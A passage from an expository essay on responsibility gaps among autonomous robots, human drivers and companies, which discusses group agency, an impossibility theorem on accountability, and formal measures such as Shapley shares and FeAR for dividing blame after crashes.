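An engineer who picks the first rule accepts slightly more wrongful departures to reduce waiting. People can defend or criticise that choice even if no module supported a particular departure.

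Some procedures create responsibility voids even if tactical voting is allowed. In an example from Duijf and Van De Putte, three experts judge whether a farming policy would increase inequality, whether it would produce a food surplus and whether the country needs one. The policy is adopted if the majority foresees no inequality and its answers to the other two questions match (both yes or both no). All three experts expect no inequality, foresee a surplus and see no need for it, so the policy is rejected. If rejecting it proves to be a mistake, none of them is responsible, because no other vote would have been at least as good at preventing rejection however the others voted, and better in some cases.

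The void arises here because foreseeing a surplus sometimes counts for the policy and sometimes against it. This kind of void provably can't occur if a "yes" to any given question always counts in the same direction. The robot's rule meets this condition because a clear path never counts against going.

### The price of avoiding voids

Institutions can rule out voids, outcomes for which no individual is responsible. But Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure never produces a void, then either one agent can force any outcome or responsibility will sometimes be "fragmented", meaning that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome.

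Their example is a hiring committee whose votes are tied among three candidates, Alice, Ben and Charlie, until the chair picks Ben. Alice and Ben work on social choice theory, while Charlie works on econometrics. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for it hiring a man, but not a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

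A controller that commanded every robot at a junction would concentrate responsibility in this way, but it could not command the human drivers. In mixed traffic, fragmentation seems acceptable. For example, one driver may be responsible for a crash happening and another, who was speeding, for its severity. Braham and van Hees also prefer fragmentation to voids, though they warn that it lets people dispute how much their part mattered. They note that the theorem counts trivial features of an outcome as well as important ones, and that the combination of choices that causes the problem may be very unlikely.

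### Denying the gap, welcoming it or sharing it out

Several philosophers reject the argument about learning machines. Himmelreich, whose definition List uses, denies that autonomous weapons leave a gap, because a commander who decides whether to deploy one controls whether it does harm. Daniel Tigard also denies that there is a gap, and turns to corrective responsibility, which concerns what should happen next, according to Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary in *The Accountability Horizon* (2026). *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that we can properly regard AI systems as objects instead of resenting them as we would a person, so they don't undermine our practice of holding people responsible.

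Himmelreich's reply works well against Matthias but less well for the cyclist, because the company had control and used it carefully. Tigard's approach still gives the company the job of finding out why the robot swerved and preventing a repeat. But it doesn't make anyone blameworthy, so a gap remains, though the approach shows that it matters less.

John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are worth having. He first described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for a harm but nobody deserves to be punished. He later argued that leaving certain tragic choices to machines can spare people a moral burden. If a car can't avoid hitting one of two pedestrians, a human driver may feel guilty for years about a choice that had no right answer. This is a good reason not to look for a culprit in such cases, but it doesn't apply to the decisions that put the car in that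 position, such as how fast it drives near a crossing.

Luciano Floridi proposes separating responsibility from fault when many individually harmless actions together cause harm. For example, a thousand delivery robots may each take the quickest route and together fill a quiet street outside a school. Floridi would hold every contributing agent fully responsible by default, whatever it intended, unless there is a reason to excuse it. If all the agents know this in advance, each has a reason to prevent the harm.

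Floridi's rule would suit the companies in the example, which could agree to spread their routes. It suits ordinary people less well, because a resident who ordered one parcel also contributed and would have to show why she should be excused. The rule seems fair for parties that can monitor the whole pattern and change their part in it, but if it applies only to them, it is close to blaming them for failing to monitor the pattern and change their part.

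### Groups as responsible agents

Another reply is that the group is responsible even though no individual is. List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Social scientists can't explain what companies and states do without treating them as agents, which List considers a good provisional reason to believe that they are. The discursive dilemma also supports the view, because in it a group can reach a verdict that no member holds.

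The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible, through sanctions against its assets or its permission to operate, might have avoided this gap.

In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members. Members can still be responsible alongside the group if they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the organisation. The engineers who chose the robot's voting rule had the role of designers.

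However, a group must be organised to count as an agent. According to List, the pedestrians on a street are not a group agent. Two rival companies whose robots meet at a junction are not one either. Group agency can therefore fill a responsibility void within a company, but not between strangers. A city that left the junction unmarked is a better candidate for responsibility, because it is a group agent and could have supplied the missing rule.

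### Artificial agents as responsible agents

List extends the argument to machines. A sufficiently autonomous robot is a new agent, much as an adult is distinct from their parents, who don't normally answer for what their adult child does. Some robots might therefore become responsible agents themselves. They would need to be able to make moral judgments and act on them, have the relevant information and control their own actions. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they meet this standard or if some person or company has accepted liability.

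In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva (2022) objects both to requiring robots to be moral agents and to transferring liability for their harms to people. The first option could keep a diagnostic system off the market even if it made fewer mistakes than doctors. A robot would also need its own money to compensate anybody, and if its manufacturer held the money, this would just be corporate responsibility. Da Silva thinks the second option is unfair because it makes people pay for harms for which, by assumption, they are not fully responsible. A company is made up of its members, so its rules can settle who answers for it, but a machine has no members. Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, at least in medicine.

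Da Silva wrote that AI able to reason was still largely conceptual, which is no longer true. The point about money still holds, since a fine or a suspended permit affects a robot's owner and not the robot. The objection to transferring liability is less convincing, because somebody has to fund the insurance and the company that profits from the risk is an obvious choice.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent that receives something from another agent decides whether to act on it, so responsibility lies downstream, and ultimately with the receiving agent's owner. In Austin, the Waymo received the assistant's "No", so under this rule Waymo is responsible for passing the bus. But Burgess would also allow responsibility to extend to AI agents themselves where tracing a decision becomes impractical.

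The rule works less well when two agents respond to each other. As Red and Blue edge into the junction, each is downstream of the other, so the rule makes both owners responsible but doesn't determine each owner's share.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that loops like this one can make accountability mathematically impossible. Their theorem concerns a loop of *n* agents, at least one human and one artificial, in which each influences the next. It combines two measures of each machine's autonomy:

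- executive autonomy, the share of its behaviour that comes from its own policy and not from one aligned with human wishes
- epistemic autonomy, the share of the uncertainty about its beliefs that its supervisor's beliefs do nothing to reduce

The product of the two is the machine's compound autonomy, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any machine in the loop. The model also assumes that the loop settles into a single equilibrium and that some outcomes depend only on the agents in that loop.

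Each agent *i* gets a share of responsibility ρᵢ for a type of outcome. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: an agent with a positive share had a causal effect on the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, where κᵢ is the probability of the outcome given what the agent did and knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

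The proof uses a lemma that no agent in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because the machines' reasoning is partly hidden. The second axiom therefore limits each share to 1 − Λ. Only the *n* agents in the loop can have a share, so the total is at most *n*(1 − Λ). If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the total is below 1, which contradicts completeness. The proof does not use the third axiom.

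For one person and one robot, the threshold is 1/2. If the robot's executive autonomy is 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.75, Λ is 0.6. Each party can then bear at most 40% of the responsibility, which leaves 20% that neither can bear. Tibebu and Shemtaga call the threshold the Accountability Horizon and say that acceptable frameworks always exist below it.

This conclusion follows mostly from the assumptions. If two human drivers each run a red light, knowing that this carries a 1% chance of a crash, and they crash, then under the second axiom each can bear at most 1% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 98% unassigned. A lone drunk driver who had a 2% chance of hitting a parked car, and hits it, can bear at most 2%. The second and fourth axioms conflict whenever an outcome was unlikely enough from everyone's point of view, as most accidents are, whether or not an autonomous machine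 is involved.

The legal principle behind the second axiom doesn't support it. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the principle that liability should match the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. That probability is judged given that the harm occurred, and for the drunk driver it is close to 100%. The axiom instead uses the probability, before the event, that the harm would occur. Foreseeing a crash as a real possibility is normally enough for blame, even if the crash is improbable.

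The lemma has a separate problem, which is that an outcome can be predictable even when the reasoning behind it is hidden. If nine robots in ten run a certain red light, a driver crossing their path can foresee a crash with high probability without knowing how they reason. A related bound in the paper's appendix accounts for this by including the outcome's overall probability, but the lemma omits that term. The claim about systems below the threshold also fails, because it requires the agents' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome to add up to at least 1. The paper assumes this, but it is false for the two drivers.

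The model also leaves out the people most likely to be responsible. An agent outside the loop has no causal effect on the outcomes, so the model gives it no share of responsibility. In the Austin school bus case, this would exclude the managers who had kept the cars running near schools, because they took no part in that morning's exchange.

Completeness is also doubtful. Braham and van Hees note that some philosophers reject the idea that responsibility consists of shares in a fixed total. Two snipers who shoot the same victim are not each half responsible for a murder. Joint and several liability makes each manufacturer liable for the injured cyclist's full €90,000, so it counts against completeness, although Tibebu and Shemtaga cite it in defence.

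Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems found no exceptions to the theorem, but they calculated the unassigned responsibility from the theorem's own formula. They acknowledge that the tests check only internal consistency, and that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of agents. For ordinary crashes, a simpler repair is to stop capping a driver's responsibility at the probability of the crash.

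## Calculating each agent's share of responsibility

Several computer scientists think an explicit method can divide responsibility for a joint outcome among the agents who produced it. Their methods assign numbers by comparing what happened with what would have happened if some agents had acted differently. If courts or companies used such a method, the parties to a crash could check the calculation and dispute particular inputs. The methods differ in what they compare and whether the numbers must add up to a fixed total.

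### How close an agent came to being decisive

An obvious test of whether someone caused an outcome is whether it would have happened without them, but this test fails when more people contributed than were needed. If eleven people vote and one side wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have changed the result by voting the other way. If the vote is 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so the test implies that nobody caused it.

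In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that handles both cases. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's choice decisive. In the 6–5 vote, *k* is 0, so each winning voter's degree is 1. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before one voter could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

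These degrees don't add up to a fixed total. The six winning voters in the 6–5 vote have a combined degree of 6, and the eleven in the 11–0 vote have a combined degree of about 1.8. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) instead divides a total of 1 using the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. In a vote, if the winning voters switch sides one at a time in random order, each voter's share is the probability that their switch reverses the result. The first switch reverses the 6–5 vote, so each of the six winning voters has a share of 1/6. The sixth switch reverses the 11–0 vote, and each of the eleven voters is equally likely to be sixth, so each has a share of 1/11.

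Baier and colleagues point out that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can be compared across cases, whereas a share only compares agents within one case. The degree is therefore more useful than a share for judging how much one person's choice mattered, but less useful for dividing a bill.

### The fishermen who each escape blame

Neither number takes account of what the agents believed or what it would have cost them to act differently. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner included both in a formula for a single agent, which Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend to groups. If an agent took action *a* and could have taken *a*′ instead, its blameworthiness relative to *a*′ is

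δ × (*N* − *c*)/*N*

where

- δ is how much more likely the agent thought the outcome was after *a* than after *a*′, or 0 if it was no more likely
- *c* is the extra cost of *a*′, or 0 if *a*′ was no more costly
- *N* is a number larger than any possible cost, and the larger it is, the less the cost matters.

The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

Suppose the technician who sent Red out with a muddy camera thought this raised the chance of a crash by 10 percentage points. Cleaning would have taken two minutes, and *N* is 60 minutes. The technician's blameworthiness is 0.1 × 58/60, or about 0.097. If cleaning had taken 45 minutes, the technician's blameworthiness would be 0.025. The formula can also use the beliefs the agent ought to have had, so a drunk driver who felt perfectly safe can still be blamed.

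The formula gives odd results for groups. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die. A fisherman's own choice matters only if exactly nine others overfish. Even if he thinks that each of the other 99 has just a 20% chance of overfishing, the probability of exactly nine is about 0.17%. His blameworthiness is therefore at most 0.0017, and the total for all 100 fishermen is less than 0.17, although together they destroyed their own fishery.

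To correct this, Friedenberg and Halpern ask what the group could have done by coordinating. They apply the same formula to the group, but δ now compares the chance of the outcome with and without coordination, and *c* includes the cost of arranging it. If the fishermen had no common language, that cost would be close to *N* and the group would deserve little blame. If they could instead have agreed on a catch limit at a cost of *N*/10, and the limit would certainly have saved the fish, the group's blameworthiness would be 0.9.

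To divide this among the members, Friedenberg and Halpern impose three conditions:

- Efficiency: the individual shares add up to the group's blameworthiness.
- Symmetry: renaming the agents makes no difference.
- Strong monotonicity: if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies conditions of this kind. Since the fishermen are all alike, each has a share of 0.009. That is still small, but the shares now add up to 0.9.

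A second example shows how an agent's beliefs affect her share. A committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees is good, and five members vote no. One of them thought she could have pressured the others at little cost, but that changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000. Her share is 0.073 of a group total of 0.390. A second member believed the same, except that changing her own vote would have cost only 500, and her share is 0.120. A member who voted yes has a share of 0.022, because she too could have pressured the others.

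Each figure is based on that member's own beliefs. Another member who voted no thought pressure would work less well, so by her beliefs the group total is only 0.317. Shares calculated this way don't add up to any single total, so they can't be used to divide a bill. Friedenberg and Halpern also allow the calculation to use the beliefs and costs that society considers reasonable instead, which a court would probably have to do.

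### The icy junction

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply the Shapley value to a junction much like Red and Blue's, but covered in snow. One automated car is heading west and another north, and they crash if neither stops. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the westbound car and 0.6 for the northbound car. In their example, neither car brakes.

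Mu and Najib start with a version of the NESS test. Under this test, a car is responsible if it belongs to a group whose actions together made the crash certain, and the others' actions alone would not have. Both cars are responsible, because a crash was certain if neither braked but not if one did.

To turn this into a degree of responsibility, the calculation assigns each group of cars the probability of a crash if the cars in the group do what they actually did and every other car does whatever makes a crash least likely. At this junction, the other cars would brake.

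- Both cars in the group: neither brakes, so the value is 1.
- Only the westbound car: the northbound car brakes and fails with probability 0.6, so the value is 0.6.
- Only the northbound car: the westbound car brakes and fails with probability 0.2, so the value is 0.2.
- Neither car: both brake, and both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The Shapley value averages what each car adds over the two orders in which the cars can join the group.

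| Order of joining | Westbound car adds | Northbound car adds |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, then northbound | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Northbound, then westbound | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, so Mu and Najib assign it to nobody. The westbound car has the larger share because braking would have given it an 80% chance of stopping, compared with 40% for the northbound car.

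This makes sense on the day of the crash, but it would reward a company for sending out cars that can't stop. If the westbound car had worn tyres and also failed to stop 60% of the time, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, and the northbound car's would rise from 0.24 to 0.32. The obvious remedy is to treat the choice of tyres as one of the company's actions. The westbound car would then be compared with one that had good tyres and braked, and its share would return to 0.64.

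A different problem arises if the westbound car brakes but slides into the junction, and the northbound car doesn't brake. By the yes-or-no test, neither car is responsible, because their actions didn't make a crash certain. Mu and Najib's formula gives the westbound car no share and the northbound car a share of only 0.08. That share is small because it measures how much the northbound car raised the risk beforehand, from 12% to 20%. After a crash, the probability that braking would have prevented it seems a much better measure of the northbound car's contribution. That probability is 0.08/0.2, or 40%.

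Robots could also use these shares when they plan. Mu and Najib multiply each agent's share by a constant λ and subtract the result from the agent's expected reward as a penalty. If the other car isn't going to brake, the westbound car avoids a penalty of 0.64λ by braking, and the northbound car avoids one of 0.24λ. The penalty therefore gives a stronger incentive to the car whose braking does more good.

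### Responsibility before and after the event

At the icy junction, both cars choose once and at the same time. When agents act in turn, some of them know more than others about what has already happened. Baier and colleagues therefore separate three kinds of responsibility:

- Forward responsibility belongs to a smallest group that could guarantee, before anything happens, that the outcome won't occur.
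- Strategic backward responsibility belongs to a smallest group that had a point, in the events as they unfolded, at which it could have guaranteed this given what it knew.
- Causal backward responsibility belongs to a smallest group that would have prevented the outcome by acting differently, assuming that everyone else kept to the same plan. The group need not have known this.

In their example, four bystanders arrive one after another at a car accident with three victims. Each bystander can save one victim. The table gives each bystander's Shapley share of responsibility for the outcome that at least one victim dies.

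| Kind of responsibility and what the bystanders did | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Strategic: only the first and third helped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal: only the first helped, and the others never would have | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Causal: only the first helped, but the fourth would have copied the third | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

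In the second row, the fourth bystander is the only one who could be sure of saving the last victim, so she bears all the strategic responsibility. The second bystander also walked past but bears none, because he could hope that the others would help. In the last row, the third bystander has the largest share because helping would have led the fourth bystander to help too.

Strategic responsibility can therefore fall entirely on the last person with a clear chance to act, as blame does in a moral crumple zone, but it can also be shared. If a "Yes" from the remote assistant in Austin would have kept the Waymo behind the school bus, the assistant could have prevented the pass on their own. Waymo could have too, by keeping its cars away from schools at those hours. If we count only these two, each has a share of 1/2. An equal split is still hard to defend, since Waymo had known about the fault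 for months.

Causal responsibility depends more on luck. In another of Baier and colleagues' examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. Each marksman has a 1/10 share of the strategic responsibility, because they could have been sure of sparing the prisoner only by all holding their fire. But the marksman with the live bullet bears all the causal responsibility.

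They also prove a link between duties before an outcome and responsibility after it, for agents who remember what they have seen and done. A group has forward responsibility exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every way the outcome can come about, and no smaller group does. So if a designer gives a duty to a group with the power to prevent crashes, then after any crash, some of its members will have had a real chance to prevent it.

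### Narrowing another agent's options

All these measures concern a particular outcome, such as a crash. But a driver can also affect others without causing one, for example by forcing a cyclist to brake. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, propose to measure how far one agent narrows another's options. Their metric, FeAR, compares the move an agent makes with the move that others expect of it:

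FeAR = (*E* − *A*)/*E*

Here *E* is the number of moves the second agent could have made without a collision if the first had done what was expected. *A* is the number of such moves it could make given what the first agent actually did. FeAR ranges from −1 to 1. George and colleagues call an agent "assertive" towards another if the value is positive and "courteous" if it is negative.

Suppose two cars on a single-lane grid each move forward one cell. If others expected both to stay still, the rear car's move cuts the front car's safe moves from six to five, so the rear car has a FeAR of 1/6, or 0.17, and is assertive. The front car's move raises the rear car's safe moves from four to five, so the front car has a FeAR of −0.25 and is courteous. If others instead expected both cars to move forward two cells, the same moves give the rear car a FeAR of −0.25 and the front car a FeAR of 0.17.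 The front car is now assertive because it is driving more slowly than expected.

The grid version allows only 17 moves. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the FeAR metric to continuous movement. A move is now an acceleration in some direction, held for a short time, and the metric measures how much of the range of accelerations is safe instead of counting safe moves. For example, a robot that makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian removes 30% of the pedestrian's options, so its FeAR is 0.3. The pedestrian slows down to make room and has a FeAR of −0.1.

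When two agents' paths cross, an agent that speeds up can be courteous (−0.2) because it clears the way sooner, and one that slows down can be assertive (0.1). A robot that always brakes when in doubt is therefore not necessarily considerate.

FeAR also doesn't depend on whether agents collide. In one scenario, an agent has another coming up behind it and a third cutting across its path. Those two score 0.2 and 0.1 whether the first agent hits either of them or gets through. FeAR could therefore help assign responsibility for near misses, and for crashes that a robot causes without touching anyone, which Waymo's published comparisons leave out.

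The individual metric fails for the same reason as the simple test in the 11–0 vote. If two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third, each scores 0, because the third would still have no safe move if only one of them had held back. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) solves this by calculating FeAR for groups, comparing what happened with what would have happened if every member had made the expected move. In one example, a robot crossing a crowd and a pedestrian both block the same two moves of another pedestrian. Neither has any effect alone, but as a group they have a positive score.

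An agent's influence can therefore be "solo", "coupled" (as with the robot and the pedestrian), or "mediated", meaning it matters only when added to what others have already done. George and colleagues use these categories to rank agents in tiers. The first tier contains agents with solo or coupled influence, and the next contains agents whose influence depends on those in the first.

All versions of FeAR treat every safe move as equally valuable. Losing the option of braking gently counts the same as losing an equally large range of violent swerves, although a pedestrian would care far more about losing the gentle braking. FeAR therefore seems more useful for choosing which encounters to investigate than for dividing compensation.

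### The choice of baseline

The example of the two cars on the lane shows that FeAR depends on what others expect of an agent. Methods that don't mention expectations must still assume what each agent would otherwise have done, and this baseline can determine the share of responsibility each agent gets.

Suppose Red and Blue both go at the unmarked junction and crash, and either could certainly have stopped. Mu and Najib's method gives each robot half the responsibility, because its baseline is that a robot stops. The priority rule makes no difference. If the baseline is instead that robots outside the group follow the rule, Blue goes and Red yields. The value of a group is then 1 if it includes Red and 0 otherwise, so Red's share is 1 and Blue's is 0.

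The change also matters at the icy junction, where the westbound car was coming from the northbound car's right. If the baseline is priority to the right, the westbound car was expected to go, so its share falls from 0.64 to 0, while the northbound car's rises from 0.24 to 0.4. If the crash injured a cyclist who lost €90,000, and the two manufacturers split that loss in proportion to the shares, the westbound car's manufacturer would pay about €65,500 under the earlier baseline and nothing under priority to the right.

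The second baseline also has a problem, because it leaves 0.6 unassigned. A car that tries to yield on this ice fails to stop 60% of the time, so most cases would end in a crash even if everyone followed the rule. A sensible norm for an icy junction would require both cars to approach slowly enough to stop. The baseline should come from the norms in force if they suit the conditions, but then people have to agree on the norms before they can calculate anyone's share.

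### More blame for better performance

Another objection, to the Shapley value itself, is that it can give an agent more blame for improving the joint result. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) show this in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, which studies agents that share a goal and achieve less than they could have. They divide the blame for the loss, which is the difference between the best possible result and the actual one. They also confirm, however, that only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition like Friedenberg and Halpern's.

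Suppose a robot and its partner carry panes of glass, and the pair's score depends on how each behaves.

| | Partner careful | Partner careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot at normal speed** | 10 | 4 |
| **Robot slow** | 6 | 5 |

If the partner is careless and the robot works at normal speed, the pair scores 4 and the loss is 6. The robot could have gained 1 point by changing its own behaviour, but changing both agents' behaviour would have gained no more than changing the partner's alone, so the robot's Shapley share is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If the robot slows down, the pair scores 5 and the loss falls to 5. The robot can now gain nothing by changing alone. A careful partner could have raised the score only to 6, and the other 4 points would have required the robot to change as well. The robot's share is therefore (0 + 4)/2 = 2, four times as high as before, even though slowing down was the best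 it could do with a careless partner.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where two agents steered one figure across a grid and the second could override the first. The second agent performed best when it accurately estimated the first one's mistakes, but its Shapley blame was not lowest then. This problem matters for mixed traffic, where robots constantly adjust to careless drivers. The robot in the glass example can avoid it by slowing down only while its partner is being careless. If the partner had been careful, the robot would not have slowed down and the score would have been 10, so the robot's share is 0.

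No method avoids the problem completely without giving something up. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that none can combine efficiency, symmetry, zero blame for agents who make no difference, and a guarantee that better performance never increases blame. They compare the Shapley value with four alternatives:

- The Banzhaf index averages what an agent adds over all groups, giving each group equal weight.
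- Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could have gained by changing alone.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could have gained.
- Average participation, their own proposal, divides what each group could have gained equally among the members who make a difference to any group, and then averages over all groups.

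Suppose four agents all make the wrong choice when at least *m* of them had to make the right one. The table shows the total blame each method assigns, as a percentage of the loss.

| *m* | Shapley | Banzhaf | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 400% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 150% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| 3 | 100% | 150% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
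| 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Under marginal contribution, an agent's blame never increases when it does better, but nobody gets any blame if two or more agents had to change, as with the fishermen. Average participation avoids both extremes. In the glass example, it lowers the robot's blame from 1.33 to 0.83 when the robot slows down. But it assigns very little blame when everyone needed to cooperate, which is often when a group most needs to know what went wrong. Its guarantee that doing better won't increase an agent's blame also holds only if the same agents still make a difference.

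Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. The Shapley value has an advantage for dividing compensation because its shares cover the whole avoidable loss. A method that doesn't penalise robots for adapting to bad partners is preferable for training them, even if it leaves some of the loss unassigned.

### Unknown policies and long calculations

These calculations assume that the investigator knows how every agent would have behaved in situations that never arose. After a crash between two companies' robots, each company knows this at best for its own robot. If a crash involves a human driver, nobody knows how that driver would have behaved.

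Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. They name this condition after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An investigator can meet the condition by calculating each agent's blame under every plausible assumption and using the lowest figure. In their experiments, using the best estimate instead tended to give agents too much blame.

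The same rule applies to uncertainty about brakes. Suppose the investigator of the icy crash knows only that the northbound car would have failed to stop with a probability *q* between 0.4 and 0.8. The westbound car's share is 0.4(1 + *q*), which is at least 0.56, and the northbound car's is 0.6(1 − *q*), which is at least 0.12. The rule assigns each car its minimum, for a total of 0.68, although at least 0.84 of the risk was avoidable. If the cyclist can claim only the assigned shares, the rule favors both companies over her. It also gives a company a reason to hide its data, since more uncertainty can only lower its share. A court could remove this incentive by assuming the worst about any company that withholds its records.

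Computing the shares can also take a long time, because the number of groups doubles with each additional agent. Two cars form four groups, counting the empty one, but 20 agents form over a million and 30 over a billion. Baier and colleagues show that a computer can quickly check whether any one group is responsible, and Mu and Najib show that calculating a share needs only a moderate amount of memory. When the agents differ, however, the computer still has to go through all the groups. The delay matters most for robots that would use the shares while driving. George and colleagues consider the original FeAR impractical in real time and suggest training a model to approximate it. A crash inquiry usually involves only a few parties and has months to work, so the unknown policies are a more serious obstacle to accountability than the computing time.

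### From a causal share to blame

Most of these researchers don't claim that their numbers measure moral blame. Mu and Najib say they are not formalising moral responsibility, and Baier and colleagues avoid the word "blameworthiness" because it involves values and intentions that their model doesn't include. FeAR leaves out what the agents believed and what happened earlier. Friedenberg and Halpern come closest to measuring moral blame, because their formula includes beliefs and costs, but they acknowledge that how far a person departed from accepted standards also matters in law.

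Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared group blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients rather than a fixed contribution from each. On this view the efficiency condition is wrong, and without it the remaining conditions do not uniquely determine the Shapley value. Joint and several liability also seems to count against efficiency, but Friedenberg and Halpern reply that legal penalties depend on more than blameworthiness. Shares still matter when the party that paid tries to recover money from the others.

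These methods seem most useful for dividing compensation among manufacturers. The EU's product liability rules don't settle how manufacturers divide it, so companies could agree on a formula and a baseline before any crash. There is some precedent. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to cases in which the damage each party did depended on what earlier parties had done, and that the results fitted some past court decisions.

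Blame also depends on whom the model includes. In the crash caused by mud on Red's camera, a model with only the two robots can't assign any blame to the technician. If we add the technician and treat Red as a machine that yields whenever it can see another car, the crash required both the dirty camera and Blue's decision to go. If the baseline is that the camera is clean and Blue stops, the technician and Blue each have a share of 1/2. If the baseline is that the camera is clean and Blue uses its priority, the technician's share is 1, which matches the ordinary judgment that the technician was to blame. But whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include the technician, and whether to include the manager who left no time for cleaning.

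## Requiring robots to give an account of what they did

Any formula for dividing responsibility needs facts about what each agent did, and after a crash the robots often store most of this information. Some researchers therefore think that, as a first step toward accountability, engineers should build robots that record what they do, explain it and respond to challenges, regardless of who deserves the blame or has to pay.

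Answerability is the usual name for the expectation that an agent will give an account of its conduct when someone with a right to one asks. It doesn't imply that a robot can deserve blame. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) distinguishes accountability from blameworthiness with the example of a lender whose software rejects creditworthy Black applicants, although it never uses their race. A regulator demands an account and finds that the lender broke no rule, wasn't careless and didn't know this would happen. The lender is accountable because it had to answer, but it isn't blameworthy. The regulator can still act on what it learned, for example by making lenders report their results every quarter. Similarly, a record showing that mud had blocked Red's camera would help the city prevent another crash, whether or not it makes sense to blame a robot.

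### Who may ask whom

For Chopra and Singh, accountability depends on standing, meaning a recognised right to an account. Anyone can ask why Red went first, but only someone with standing can insist on a reply. The norms they sketch for driverless cars create such rights. For instance, manufacturers promise owners that they will install every update the regulator requires, and the regulator promises the public that it will investigate incidents and document their causes. An owner can then insist that the manufacturer explain a missing update, and the public can insist that the regulator explain a missing investigation.

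Being accountable for an action is different from being traceable as the one who did it. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a loss of privacy even if nobody can trace the attacker. Someone who gets a friend to break a rule for them also remains accountable, even if the violation can be traced only to the friend. A recorder in every robot would make accounts more accurate, but somebody would still have to decide who may demand an account.

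*Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) represents an agent's right to ask another for an account as an "accountability agreement". Under the agreement AA(*x*, *y*, *r*, *u*), once condition *r* holds, agent *y* may ask agent *x* for an account of process *u*, and *x* must give one. Agent *x* need not have carried out *u* itself, but it must be able to find out what happened.

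Their example is an automated yoghurt line. A robotic arm fetches a cup while a sensor readies the filler. The filler then fills the cup, and a packager puts on the lid. A supervisor program answers to the user for the whole line but performs none of these steps, so it needs agreements with the machines that do. One of them is

AA(packager, supervisor, cup filled, lid on)

which lets the supervisor ask about the lid once the cup is full. Suppose the packager runs out of lids. It can't order more, and it may not know what else the delay affects. It reports the shortage to the supervisor, which has the duty to order new stock. (Baldoni and colleagues have the filler make this report, apparently by mistake, since their own rules put the packager in charge of lids.) A sanction would have achieved nothing here, because the packager had no lids to put on.

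A chain of reports provably runs from every step to the top if two conditions hold. Each step must have an agent responsible for it, and any agent that owes an account of a step must either have carried it out or be able to demand an account from one that did. The proof doesn't guarantee that failures will be repaired, since designers have to foresee each kind of failure and assign someone to deal with it. It also assumes that the reports are true.

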